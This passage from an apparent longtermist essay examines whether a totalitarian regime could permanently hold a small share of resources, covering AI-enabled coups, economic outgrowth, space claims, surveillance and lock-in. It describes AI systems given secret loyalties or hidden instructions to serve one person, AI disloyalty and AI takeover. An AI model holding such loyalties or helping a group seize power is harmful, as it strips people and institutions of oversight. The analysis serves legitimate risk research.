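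An agreement on space could make a regime more likely to gain a lasting share in this way. MacAskill and Moorhouse want countries to settle the rules early, so that none has to race for resources or try to dominate the others. But an agreement acceptable to all the major powers would probably have to give something to the autocracies among them. Preventing a worse regime from taking everything may involve guaranteeing a small share to a bad one.

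### A coup with the help of AI

A small group could also seize a state that isn't yet totalitarian. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. If AI systems did these jobs and obeyed one person, this check on power would disappear. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention several ways to gain control of an automated army, including a cyber-attack, instructions that an insider hides in the software, and an order from a sitting leader who wants to stay in power. A company with the most advanced AI might instead build its own army.

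*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) identifies three main dangers. First, AI systems may be loyal to the head of an institution instead of the law. Second, someone may give them secret loyalties. Third, a few people may have exclusive access to the most powerful systems, which would give them better strategy, weapons and hacking than anyone who might resist them. Each route to power can fail, since an official can refuse to install an AI army that answers to one person, testers may discover a hidden loyalty, and exclusive access lasts only until others build or obtain similar systems.

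A coup changes who controls a country's resources but not the amount. The United States produces 26.1% of world output at market exchange rates, so a group that took control of it would start with far more than 1%. To start with about 1%, a group would have to take over a middle-sized country. Most such countries don't build the most advanced AI, so the plotters would probably have to rely on foreign systems, which the makers might be able to restrict or disable.

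The coups that seem easiest to carry out with AI are therefore in the countries where success would bring a much larger share. The new rulers might still end up with only 1% if other nuclear powers stopped them from expanding while their economy fell behind. But people who worry about coups in leading AI countries mostly fear something closer to world domination.

### Outgrowing other countries

A country might also gain a dominant position without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the fact that if all countries grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes don't change. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn output into more labour, which produces more output, and its growth rate may rise as it gets bigger. Forethought models this as

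Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time, and k sets how quickly growth speeds up. Take k as 1, and let one country start with an output of 2 and another with 1. At t = 0.4 their outputs are 10 and 1.67, so the leader is six times as large instead of twice as large. At t = 0.49 they are 100 and 1.96, and the leader is about 51 times as large. The formula makes the leader's output infinite at t = 0.5, which is impossible, so it can describe only a period before growth runs into physical limits.

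The model treats each country as a separate economy. If the other countries trade with one another, they grow as a single bloc, and a leader with a quarter of world output would fall behind a bloc with three-quarters. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with its allies. Forethought thinks the United States could reach this level, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%.

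The leader would also have to do without some foreign goods. No country can make advanced computer chips alone, and in Forethought's illustration, cutting off trade reduces every country's output to a third of its previous level. But the countries' relative sizes would stay the same, and if economies doubled every few weeks, they would soon make up the loss. The leader could also separate from the others gradually, or use the threat of separation to get a trade deal that kept it ahead.

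Copying is a more serious obstacle. Countries behind the frontier can grow faster than the leader because they don't have to discover everything themselves, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. The leader's companies would also want to sell AI services abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. German workers might then use American AI to build robots in German factories, and those robots would build more. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made its citizens richer. Forethought thinks only a large and well-coordinated effort could succeed, perhaps by a group that had staged a coup or by an alliance against authoritarian countries.

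A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects much less copying, because once AI systems have replaced a company's human staff, no employees are left to leak its secrets or spy for a rival. The commenter thinks that even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else if it had a lead of years, or perhaps months, and the others neither attacked it nor imposed a very strict trade embargo. The prediction about copying is plausible for secrets inside a data centre, but less so for robots and chips, which foreigners can buy and take apart.

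If a country or alliance outgrows the rest of the world, its share of resources approaches 100%, and a regime among the losers could be left with 1%. Forethought considers the most likely version to be that the United States and its allies extend their current restrictions on chip exports and outgrow authoritarian countries. An autocracy that now has a fifth of world output might keep its territory, its government and 1% of all resources.

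In that case, the technology would have reduced the regime's share instead of helping it seize one. The regime's 1% would be an improvement on a future in which it kept a fifth of all resources, but still a loss compared with one in which it had collapsed.

### How far behind a regime would have to be

The regime's final share depends on how many times the leading economies double before its own economy starts growing at the same rate. Suppose the regime begins with 20% of world output. If it starts one doubling late, its share falls to 11%. A delay of three doublings reduces it to 3%, and a delay of between four and five reduces it to 1%. Falling to 1% would therefore take a delay of between four and five years if economies doubled every year, or between four and five months if they doubled every month.

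AI techniques have been hard to keep secret so far. Forethought points out that the Chinese developers of DeepSeek-R1 copied and improved on American companies' training techniques, and that OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of its performance. If copying kept a regime only three months behind, its share would still fall from 20% to 3% with monthly doublings, but only to about 17% with yearly doublings.

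A regime's industry could be further behind than its AI, because a government that copies a model still needs chips to run it and robots to act on its instructions. No economy yet has robots building most of its robots, so nobody knows how many doublings of output a given lead in AI would produce. A lagging regime could also catch up once the leaders reached the limits of technology and stopped growing. It would be left with 1% permanently only if the others divided up space before it caught up.

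Forethought also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. In its example, a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion worth of machines and other physical capital, and has nine months before its rivals catch up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would end with $512 trillion, more than half of the total. Forethought at first thought growth that fast was unlikely. It expected capital to double about once a year just after the arrival of AGI (AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work), but later considered the faster growth more plausible.

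Getting 1% is much easier. If the rest of the world's capital stays at $400 trillion, the company needs about $4 trillion, which it would reach by doubling twice in nine months. If it grew at a rate of one doubling a year, it would have $1.7 trillion after nine months, or about 0.4%. So a company that fell far short of domination could still hold a share close to the one in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example. To reasonably count as a totalitarian regime, it would also have to escape its own government's control and rule people as well as own things.

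### Claiming resources in space first

Whoever gets to space first might turn a temporary lead into lasting ownership. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with Russia, which had better weapons than many of its neighbours and increased its territory about fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900. Modern Russia still draws much of its power from that land. In space, a state could gain even more without taking anything that others were using. An industry already in space would also have a physical advantage, because later arrivals would first have to escape Earth's gravity.

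For this route, a regime needs cheap launches and machines that can build more machines from asteroids or the Moon. It also needs its rivals to hold back until it is too late to respond, and they might not. If one country's collectors were going to give it thousands of times as much energy as everyone else has, the others would have a strong reason to destroy the first few or launch their own.

Forethought leaves open whether the first country would take everything. If countries could claim resources only in proportion to their output, a country with 60% of world output would get 60% of the solar system, and a regime with 1% would get 1%. If a small head start were decisive, the same country might take more than 90%, and a regime with 1% of output would probably get nothing. A regime holding 1% of the resources is therefore most likely if several powers of similar strength reach space at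 about the same time, or if a late starter claims what the others haven't yet reached.

Existing law forbids such claims, but not very effectively. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, no country may make any part of space its own by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or in any other way. Countries must also authorise and supervise what their companies do there, so a government can't avoid the ban by letting a company make the claim. But the treaty leaves all countries free to use space and sets no limit on how much sunlight a country may collect, so a regime could surround much of the Sun with solar panels while insisting that it owned only the panels.

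The law on minerals has become more permissive since then. The 1979 Moon Agreement declares the resources of the Moon and the rest of the solar system the common heritage of mankind, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A 2015 US law lets US citizens own what they extract from asteroids and other bodies. The Artemis Accords, a legally non-binding political commitment first signed by the United States and seven other countries in 2020, state that extracting resources isn't in itself a national claim to the place they come from.

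If a regime can own everything it removes from an asteroid, the ban on owning the asteroid won't protect much. The Outer Space Treaty also has no enforcement body, and a country can leave it with a year's notice. Its main use may be to give other countries a justification for acting. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect other countries to be more willing to stop a seizure, while they still can, if it clearly breaks international law. For the violation to be clear, the law would need rules about quantities of energy and material, which none of these agreements contains.

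### Published probabilities

There seems to be no published estimate of the chance that a totalitarian regime will permanently seize a small share of all resources. The nearest estimates are for something larger. 80,000 Hours gives a 25% chance that future technology will make it technically possible for a ruler to entrench themselves, a 25% chance that someone will then try, and a 5% chance that they will gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed. The product is about 0.3% over roughly the next century. 80,000 Hours calls the calculation rough and says it is very uncertain about all three numbers.

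The economist Bryan Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He lowers this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall during that time, and raises it to 25% if it falls to one. If he is right, having many independent countries makes total domination much less likely, but it may not stop a regime from ending up with a small share of resources.

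A partial seizure doesn't require a decisive advantage over everyone else, so the 5% in the 80,000 Hours calculation is probably too low for it. Suppose instead that every attempt to entrench a regime succeeds and wins it 1% of all resources. The chance of this happening is 25% × 25%, or about 6%. Assume also that good handling could remove the whole risk, that the regime would waste the resources, and that other people would have achieved half of what was possible with them. The expected loss is then 0.03% of an ideal future, which is less than a third of the threshold for a grand challenge.

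The 25% chance that anyone will try also looks too low if existing autocracies count, since there are 35 closed ones and nearly all of their rulers want to stay in power. Raising it to 100% brings the loss to about 0.125%, just above the threshold. But this still assumes that good handling removes the whole danger, which is least likely for regimes that already exist. If the best policies reduced an autocracy's chance of surviving until the division from 60% to 55%, they would be worth only 0.025% for a regime that would take 1% of all resources if it survived, but 0.5%, or five times the threshold, for one that would take 20%.

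## Whether a regime could keep its share permanently

No totalitarian regime that has fallen lasted a century. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four years, the Nazis ruled Germany for twelve, and the Soviet Communists held power for 74. If a regime with 1% of all resources lasted no longer, d in the loss formula would be practically zero, however many galaxies it had claimed. So the example requires both a technology that lets a regime seize resources and something that removes the causes that brought earlier regimes down.

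### What has ended totalitarian regimes

80,000 Hours names foreign enemies, resistance at home and the problem of succession as reasons past regimes did not last. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge. The Soviet Union collapsed a few years after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. Regimes have also softened without falling. In extracts from a book chapter, published on Econlib (2005), Bryan Caplan notes that the Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives.

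Caplan asks whether these regimes were inherently short-lived or just unlucky. He thinks succession is the key to lasting, and that freer neighbours make it harder. To keep up with other countries, a regime has to let its future leaders learn from them. Those leaders may then see how others live and stop believing in the system they will inherit. If the regime cuts off contact, it falls dangerously behind. Caplan therefore fears any technology that solves the succession problem, and any movement towards a world government, which would have no freer neighbours.

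Records of other governments also suggest that the main danger comes from insiders. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig 2018) catalogues more than 1,900 regimes of all kinds between 1789 and 2016. They most commonly ended through coups and changes that the rulers themselves guided. Popular protest matters more than it used to, but it still accounts for a minority of cases. *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy* (Frantz and Wright) reports that 44 authoritarian regimes fell between 2000 and 2017, ten to protests and 19 through elections. A totalitarian regime wouldn't hold an election that it could lose, so it would avoid the most common ending in that period.

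### How long autocracies last

The typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted nearly 25 years since, according to an analysis by Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright that Democracy Digest reports. They link the change to digital technology. Another possible explanation is that the weakest dictatorships fell when the Cold War ended, leaving the more durable ones.

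A regime's origins matter at least as much. Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change Part II* reports research showing that autocracies that began in revolution last nearly 40 years on average, compared with 15 for other autocracies. A common explanation is that revolutionaries who survive a civil war emerge with a united leadership, a loyal army and no organised rivals.

All such averages depend on what counts as the end of a regime. One widely used dataset treats Iran from 1925 until the Shah fled in 1979 as a single regime, while Djuve and her colleagues split it at the Allied invasion of 1941 and again at the coup of 1953. For the same countries and years, they count 925 regimes where the other dataset has 487. The 1% example needs a loose standard for what counts as the same regime, because it depends on whether the share stays in the hands of people who use it badly. A palace coup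 that replaces one tyrant with another makes little difference to that.

Even on a generous reading, these figures fall far short of permanence. A regime with a 2.5% chance of falling each year lasts 40 years on average, and its chance of lasting a thousand years is about one in a hundred billion. Making dictators somewhat more secure, as digital tools may have done, would do little to change this, because permanence requires a yearly risk close to zero.

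### North Korea

North Korea is the closest real example of a 1% regime. The Kim family has ruled it since 1948, longer than the Communists ruled the Soviet Union. The country has about 0.3% of the world's people and under 0.1% of its output. The regime has nevertheless survived a war with the United States and its allies, the loss of its Soviet patron, a famine in the 1990s and two successions.

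Each possible cause of collapse has failed to bring down North Korea for a different reason. Chinese troops saved the government in 1950, and its artillery and nuclear weapons have since made an invasion too dangerous for anyone to attempt. The police state has prevented organised resistance. Power has passed from father to son, and a reader quoted in Bet On It's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* suggests that this distinguishes North Korea from the Soviet Union. In this reader's view, ruthless dictators usually eliminate everyone who resembles them, so a milder person takes over, but a dictator can trust a son and train him to be just as brutal. Another reader doubts this because a family offers few candidates and the children of extreme people tend to be less extreme. The present ruler, Kim Jong Un, spent part of his schooling in Switzerland,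 so contact with a freer country doesn't always have the effect Caplan describes.

North Korea's survival is good evidence that a small, poor and hated regime can hold out for decades against far richer neighbours, but weaker evidence that such a regime can keep its share. Into the 1960s North Korea was about as rich per person as South Korea. It has kept its territory since then, but its share of the world's output has shrunk because other countries have grown much faster.

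### Surveillance and automated force

A regime that wants to prevent revolt has to find its opponents and have people willing to act against them. AI could help with both. The best evidence on finding opponents comes from China, where Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied facial recognition in *AI-tocracy*. They matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported by news media between 2014 and 2020 with a database of nearly three million government contracts. In 28,023 of those contracts, police and other security bodies bought from companies that make facial-recognition AI.

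Local security agencies bought more of this technology in the quarter after unrest, along with more high-resolution cameras, and agencies that had bought more AI went on to hire fewer police. The purchases' effect on unrest is harder to measure. Officials buy AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the AI caused the unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but which officials don't control. Weather that encourages protest led to less unrest where security agencies had already built up more AI. AI that schools, hospitals and other public bodies had bought made no such difference, so the effect probably came from policing and not from some general advantage of the places that buy AI.

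The contracts also strengthened the industry. Within two years of its first contract from an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Its chance of starting to export tripled. Repression and innovation can therefore reinforce each other, which matters for a regime that needs to keep up with its rivals.

Beraja and colleagues don't think that China's stability rests mainly on AI, and fewer local protests don't mean that the government can't fall. In November 2022, after the period they studied, people in many Chinese cities protested against COVID lockdowns, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. The cameras did not prevent the protests, though the Communist Party was never in serious danger of losing power.

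*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian, 2026) points out that this kind of control is limited by the need to choose a threshold for raising the alarm in any system that predicts dissent. With a low threshold, the police punish many innocent people and create new enemies, while with a high one they miss real threats. In a country of 26 million where one person in 10,000 is plotting, a test that is right 99% of the time correctly flags about 2,600 plotters and wrongly flags about 260,000 other people.

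Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that repression also leaves a regime's AI with little to learn from, because frightened people hide what they think. An earlier abstract of this research, in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), reports that AI censors in China became less accurate as earlier censorship increased. Carnegie Endowment (2026) also sees limits to training the AI on posts from freer countries instead.

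These are serious problems for today's systems, but they all come from having to guess what people think. A regime with enough cameras, robots and AI officers might not need to guess. It could let its subjects think what they liked and stop them whenever they tried to act. Whether it could trust the machines is a harder question. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that it could not, because no one can frighten an AI agent into obedience or inspire it to love the leader. If that is right, a dictator who replaces soldiers with AI could still face disloyalty, now from the AI. The regime would need AI that reliably pursues the goals it is given, which it would also need to solve the succession problem.

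### Rulers and successors that don't change

Dictators have often tried to avoid succession by prolonging their own lives. 80,000 Hours mentions that Kim Il-sung, North Korea's founder, funded longevity research and received blood transfusions from young Koreans. Nursultan Nazarbayev, who ruled Kazakhstan for decades, spent millions of dollars of state money on similar research, which reportedly produced only a yogurt drink.

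AI might help a regime keep its share permanently. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have uploaded his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or trained an AI to imitate him closely. Every member of the Politburo, the police and the army could then have been a copy of Stalin. Medicine might also stop rulers from ageing, or a ruler could die and leave an AI in charge with instructions to continue the regime.

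A regime could also keep power by shaping the views of its population. MacAskill expects that most beings created after the arrival of AGI will be AIs whose preferences someone has chosen, and that people will eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then rule a population that sincerely approves of the dictatorship, without needing to watch or terrorise it. In a chapter quoted in Bet On It's *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, Caplan had already considered a cruder method, in which a regime protects itself by using genetic tests, since political views are partly heritable.

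People might even fix their own beliefs. A zealot with enough control over their own mind could make their faith immune to evidence and choose to keep wanting it that way. This would be sad but limited in an ordinary society, but if the zealot were a ruler who never died, a dictatorship would lose one of its last ways to improve, which is for the ruler to have a change of mind.

### Storing goals and checking them for drift

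*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most detailed account of how an institution could keep the same goals for a very long time. They argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve complicated goals without losing any information, and to build institutions that competently pursue those goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim that this is feasible, not that people will probably do it.

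Later judges have to decide what the words of a written constitution mean, whereas a stored mind could answer questions about cases that nobody had foreseen. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever a dispute arose over the US Constitution. Digital error correction can keep the stored file exact. If the institution kept copies in many places, it would lose the file only if a disaster struck all of them at once or someone deliberately destroyed every copy.

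But an exact copy of the goals doesn't guarantee that the AI systems doing the work will keep following them. Those systems have to learn, and in humans, learning and values are mixed together. If AI minds are similar, new experiences might sometimes change what they want. Finnveden and his colleagues suggest several checks:

- For an important decision, the institution starts up a fresh copy of the original mind, which has had no chance to drift, and tells it only what it needs to know.
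- Because the way in which someone explains a situation can bias the answer, the institution briefs several copies differently and has them debate.
- AI systems with routine jobs return regularly to an earlier, well-tested state.
- Where a job needs long experience, other systems with less experience supervise the one that does it, and block any disastrous action.
- Many systems with slightly different backgrounds vote.

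Voting greatly reduces the risk of a wrong decision if errors are independent. If each of eleven systems has a 1% chance of judging wrongly, the chance that a majority does so is less than one in two billion. Voting offers no protection against an error that all eleven share, such as a flaw in the original mind or an argument that persuades every copy. For these cases, Finnveden and his colleagues say a cautious institution could keep its systems away from anything that might change their values. It could forbid some kinds of philosophy, or stop technological and social change altogether.

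They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to. Someone would first have to learn how to give AI systems the intended goals, which they say nobody yet knows how to do. If that problem remains unsolved while AI becomes more powerful, they expect AI systems with unintended goals to end up in control, in which case the regime would lose its share too.

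### Neighbours with 99 times the resources

Loyal machines and unchanging goals protect a regime from revolt and succession problems, but not from foreign enemies. Finnveden and his colleagues draw their strongest conclusion only for an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up and defend, or one that nobody can challenge. Such an institution could stop others from building dangerous weapons, growing into rivals or escaping into space. A regime with 1% of all resources could not stop neighbours with 99 times as much from doing any of these things.

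These neighbours also make it harder for the regime to prevent drift. Its safest course is to stop learning, since learning might change its AI systems' values. But if it stops while its neighbours continue, they will soon have better weapons. This is Caplan's dilemma again, with AI systems in place of promising young officials. The dilemma would end only at technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which civilisation has discovered nearly everything it ever will. After that, the regime could stop learning without falling behind.

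MacAskill accepts that a single country could lock in its own institutions without controlling the world. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he says that this would last indefinitely if the country later became dominant or could stably keep its share of global power. A 1% regime would need to keep its share, which he suggests might happen through a binding treaty or a lasting advantage for defenders.

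Under the treaty, both sides would build their military and police AI to uphold the agreement, and each would inspect the other's systems to confirm this. The richer side might agree to avoid a war, just as South Korea and the United States have tolerated the Kim regime instead of fighting it. But the regime would have to let its enemies examine the AI systems that keep it in power. Its neighbours would have to give up any chance of freeing its subjects, and some would surely refuse.

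### Whether star systems would be easy to defend

Conditions are defence-dominant when a holder of territory can keep it against a much stronger attacker. MacAskill thinks this could plausibly be true of star systems, in which case whoever first received them could hold them indefinitely.

Distance is the main reason to expect that a regime could keep its share permanently. The star nearest to the Sun is more than four light years away, so an attacker must send everything it will need on a journey of at least several years. The defender has the whole output of a star and may have had thousands of years to prepare. An attacker who wants to capture the system must also slow down on arrival, which takes a lot of energy and makes a surprise attack less likely. Between galaxies, the journey takes millions of years, and by then the reason for the war may have disappeared.

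History gives one reason to doubt that a regime could keep its share permanently. MacAskill himself points out that castles and trenches favoured defenders only until someone invented a way to overcome them. For a regime to be permanent, defence would have to be stronger than attack at technological maturity, and nobody knows what weapons will exist then.

Destroying a system may also be much easier than capturing it. A one-kilogram object at 99% of the speed of light carries as much energy as about 130 megatons of TNT, more than twice the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. If someone launched it from ten light years away, the defender could see the launch only about five weeks before impact. A defender could spread out its population and industry to survive such attacks, and an attacker who wanted resources would gain little from wrecking them. But a regime that was torturing people might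 face enemies who only wanted to stop the torture.

The regime's position would also matter. If its territory formed one solid block, most of its systems would lie far from any enemy, and those on the border would face neighbours of about their own strength, because distant allies would take too long to arrive. If its systems were scattered, each would be surrounded. So the ratio of 99 to 1 exaggerates the danger to a solid block but not to scattered systems. The imbalance would be most dangerous before settlement began, when the regime and its rivals were still within a few light hours of each other in the solar system.

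A strong defence would also protect rebels. An order might take millions of years to arrive, so no capital could govern 200 million galaxies directly. Each system would need its own forces and its own copy of the regime's goals. If systems drifted from those goals or revolted, the same conditions that kept foreign enemies out would stop the loyal systems from retaking them, and the regime would permanently lose its territory piece by piece.

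### When the share stays fixed, grows or vanishes

If defence holds, the regime keeps its territory, but its share still depends on how fast others expand into unclaimed space. A regime that grew 0.1 percentage points a year faster than everyone else would go from 1% to half of all resources in about 4,600 years. If it grew 0.1 points slower, its share would fall to about 0.01% in the same time. The share could therefore stay at exactly 1% only if something kept growth rates equal, or once people had divided up everything within reach and no one could take anyone else's part.

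After that, the share would change mainly by consent. The regime could sell galaxies, or buy them from people who cared less about the distant future. It might also extort them, if threats worked. MacAskill grants that owners might trade or give away star systems, but thinks the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one. This seems right for ordinary owners, whose trades would mostly be small relative to their holdings. It is less certain for a patient regime that never sold anything, since it could accumulate far more than 1% over billions of years. The original seizure would then be much more serious than its size suggested.

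### The case for expecting effects to fade

Many longtermists doubt that anything short of extinction has predictable effects on the very long-term future. They say that other effects "wash out", meaning that later events eventually overwhelm them. Extinction is the exception because nothing afterwards can undo it.

History gives reason to doubt that a regime could keep its share permanently. Rulers have founded dynasties, written constitutions and wiped out rival faiths to fix the future in their favour, but almost none of them got the future they intended. A regime's character might also change while its name stays the same. The same party governed China in 1970 and 1990, but anyone who predicted the government's conduct in 1990 from how it was treating its people in 1970 would have been badly wrong.

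AI systems may have this problem too. A stored goal can stay the same while its meaning changes. An AI instructed to obey the founder's rightful heir might, ten thousand years later, have to apply that instruction to a civilisation with a million edited copies of the founder, some of them merged with other minds. Consulting the original mind helps only if it can understand the question, and whoever teaches it the new concepts will influence its answer. Finnveden and his colleagues also admit that all institutions willing to do serious philosophy might eventually behave similarly. If they did, only regimes that refused to think about some questions could keep their original goals.

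Very improbable events also become likely over billions of years, and the regime could lose its share to any one of them, such as an unforeseen weapon, a flaw in every copy of the AI or a meeting with aliens.

MacAskill replies that past change is a poor guide to future change. A roulette ball moves unpredictably before settling in one slot, and he thinks history may soon settle in a similar way as the main causes of change end. Those causes have been rulers' deaths, their inability to control what their successors wanted, new inventions, natural disasters and rulers' own mistakes. Immortality and AI could remove the first two, and technological maturity could remove most of the rest.

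He also thinks the sceptics apply their doubts unevenly. Most of them want to prevent an AI takeover, but an AI that took over would probably build a large civilisation of its own, so they must think they can predict that it would be worse than a human one. He sees no strong reason why someone could make that judgement and have no view about whether the United States or China should dominate the future. Extinction isn't fully exempt from these doubts either, because other species or aliens might replace us with something equally good, and that chance could make preventing extinction worth 75% less than it seems.

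MacAskill argues that a regime doesn't have to secure its whole future at once. It could make itself safe for ten years, use those years to become safe for another twenty, then use the twenty to become safe for forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the regime has a 10% chance of failing in each period, and each period is twice as long as the one before, it has about a 6% chance of lasting a billion years, which takes 27 periods. If the chance of failure starts at 10% and halves each period, the regime has about an 81% chance of never falling.

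These replies show that the future could settle into a lasting state, and that a regime might be able to bring this about. They are less convincing for a regime with 1% of resources than for a world government, which is MacAskill's example of escape velocity. A small regime's neighbours would be using the same years to secure themselves, with far greater resources. The future may also settle into a state in which the regime no longer exists. On the other hand, the sceptics' best historical evidence comes from a world in which every ruler died within a few decades. MacAskill's personal estimate is that this century will remove about a third of the uncertainty over how good the future will be, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover, so he expects most of the uncertainty to remain.

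### A small chance of collapse in every century

A regime with a 1% chance of collapsing in each century would be far more stable than any government in history. It would last 10,000 years on average, about twice as long as people have been writing. But if the future lasts a billion years and the regime's share has the same value in every year, d is 0.00001, the average fraction of that time for which the regime would hold its share. The loss from even the worst wasteful seizure of 1% would then be one ten-thousandth of the threshold for a grand challenge.

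For d to reach a tenth, the chance of collapse has to be about one in a million per century. Nobody could verify such a figure in advance, which looks like a decisive objection to the 1% example.

The risk of collapse isn't enough to set the example aside, because nobody knows how large it would be, and the average value of d depends mostly on the most stable possibilities. If someone is 90% sure that the regime would face a 1% risk per century, and gives a 10% chance to its being truly unable to fall, their d is just over 0.1, which is 10,000 times higher than before. To dismiss the example on these grounds, a sceptic has to be confident that near-perfect stability is impossible, not just unlikely. Still, a d of 0.1 reduces the loss by nine-tenths, which leaves all but the most favourable cases below the threshold.

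A regime with a 1% chance of falling in every century will almost certainly fall eventually. But if there is only a 1% chance that it will ever fall, at least 99% of the expected loss remains, as in the global dictatorship that Greaves describes. She points out that if existential catastrophes were defined by actual outcomes instead of probabilities, people living under such a dictatorship could never be sure that one had occurred.

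### Lock-in that nobody can see

People outside a regime might not know that it had become permanent. In Greaves's case *Secret lock-in*, powerful AI has made a dictatorship impossible to remove, but only the dictators' inner circle knows this. A resistance movement forms and reasonably hopes to win. If the secret never came out, humanity might go on reasonably hoping until the end of its history.

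Her case concerns the whole world, but the same thing could happen within a 1% regime. Its neighbours might see an ordinary dictatorship that would probably fall in time, as others had, and decide to wait. Each year that it survived would be weak evidence that it had locked itself in. If they first put the chance of lock-in at 10%, and thought that an ordinary dictatorship had a 3% chance of falling each year, their estimate should rise to about 34% after 50 years and 70% after 100. If people were dividing up space during those years, the regime would have received its share before its neighbours had good reason to think that the regime would keep it.

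## Whether a loss this small should be a priority

Even if a regime could seize 1% of all resources and keep them forever, people with limited time and money would still need a reason to work on preventing it, because the value of working on a problem depends on more than its size. A huge problem may be impossible to influence, or so many people may already be working on it that one more would make little difference.

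Researchers who compare causes therefore often multiply three quantities:

- *Scale* is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem.
- *Tractability* is the percentage of the problem that people would solve by increasing the effort on it by 1%.
- *Neglectedness* is the percentage by which one extra dollar, or one extra worker, increases that effort.

The product is the good that the extra dollar or worker does.

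### When the smaller problem deserves the next dollar

Suppose that existential risk is 20% and that people would otherwise achieve half of what an ideal civilisation could. Removing the risk would then add 10% of the ideal. A technology that makes a permanent seizure of 1% of resources 20 percentage points more likely would subtract roughly 0.1%. Suppose also that the two problems are equally tractable, with each 1% increase in effort solving 0.05% of either. The spending figures below are invented.

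| | 1% seizure | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.1% | 10% |
| Current spending per year | $5 million | $1 billion |
| Increase from an extra $1 million | 20% | 0.1% |
| Part of the problem solved | 1% | 0.005% |
| Gain in expected value | 0.001% | 0.0005% |

The extra million does twice as much good against the seizure, although existential risk is a hundred times larger, because the fraction of the seizure problem it solves is 200 times as large as the fraction of existential risk it would have removed. Any ratio above 100 would make the seizure the better use of the money. If the seizure were half as tractable, the money would do equal good on either problem. If the seizure's scale were 0.03%, as in the rough estimate based on 80,000 Hours' probabilities, the ratio would have to exceed 300.

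The advantage is also temporary, so it can justify spending the next few million dollars on the seizure, but not most of the budget. Once spending on the seizure reached $10 million a year, another million would increase it by only 10% and would do as much good as a million spent on existential risk. From then on, existential risk should get about a hundred times as much money as the seizure.

MacAskill thinks that work on improving the future, rather than ensuring there is one, will stay extremely neglected. In the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett 2025), a written discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he pointed out that the US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. He doesn't expect anyone to spend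 that much, but he expects spending to grow as the dangers become obvious. By contrast, he sees almost no interest in how people will use resources outside the solar system.

Toby Tremlett, who organised the discussion, doubted this use of the $10 million figure. Departments use it to choose between small safety measures, so it may not reflect what a government would pay to avoid extinction. A totalitarian seizure may also be less neglected than distant galaxies, because many governments already spend heavily on containing hostile autocracies.

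Tyler John, a philosopher and philanthropic adviser, argued in Tremlett's symposium that conflict with powerful people makes a cause less neglected, which favours changes that don't redistribute power until the future. A regime would spend money resisting attempts to stop it, while few people yet care enough about distant galaxies to fight over the rules for dividing them.

MacAskill's argument about tractability relies mainly on experience. A decade earlier, he was very sceptical that anyone could do much about AI takeover or engineered pathogens, and dozens of organisations now work on them. This is a good reason to fund some research into a barely explored problem. It is weaker evidence that the research will succeed, because people are more likely to remember the hopeless-looking causes that later grew than the ones that never did.

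Some arguments for improving the future don't apply to a small seizure. John supposes that there is a 90% chance of extinction, and that the best futures are 1,000 times as good as what we should otherwise expect if we survive. If an ordinary surviving future is worth 1, the expected value is 0.1. Removing the risk of extinction adds 0.9, while making every surviving future one of the best adds 99.9, which is 111 times as much (John says ten times, but his numbers give 111). Preventing the certain loss of 1% of an ordinary surviving future adds only 0.001.

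### What people could do

MacAskill lists possible actions in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*. He warns that nobody has examined them closely, and he expects many to turn out misguided or even harmful. The actions affect partial seizures and existential risk to very different degrees.

Delaying irreversible decisions helps mainly with existential risk. Slower AI progress would give researchers more time to make AI systems safe and governments more time to react. Forethought suggests that a country with a long lead could pause without losing it. Or the United States could limit how many power stations it builds each year and see whether China did the same. Neither could easily cheat for long without the other noticing, and the leaders of both have reason to fear an economy that doubles every six months. But a slowdown could make the problem of partial seizures worse. An autocracy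 a few months behind the leaders loses much less of its share if economies grow slowly, so it could still have a large share when people divide up space.

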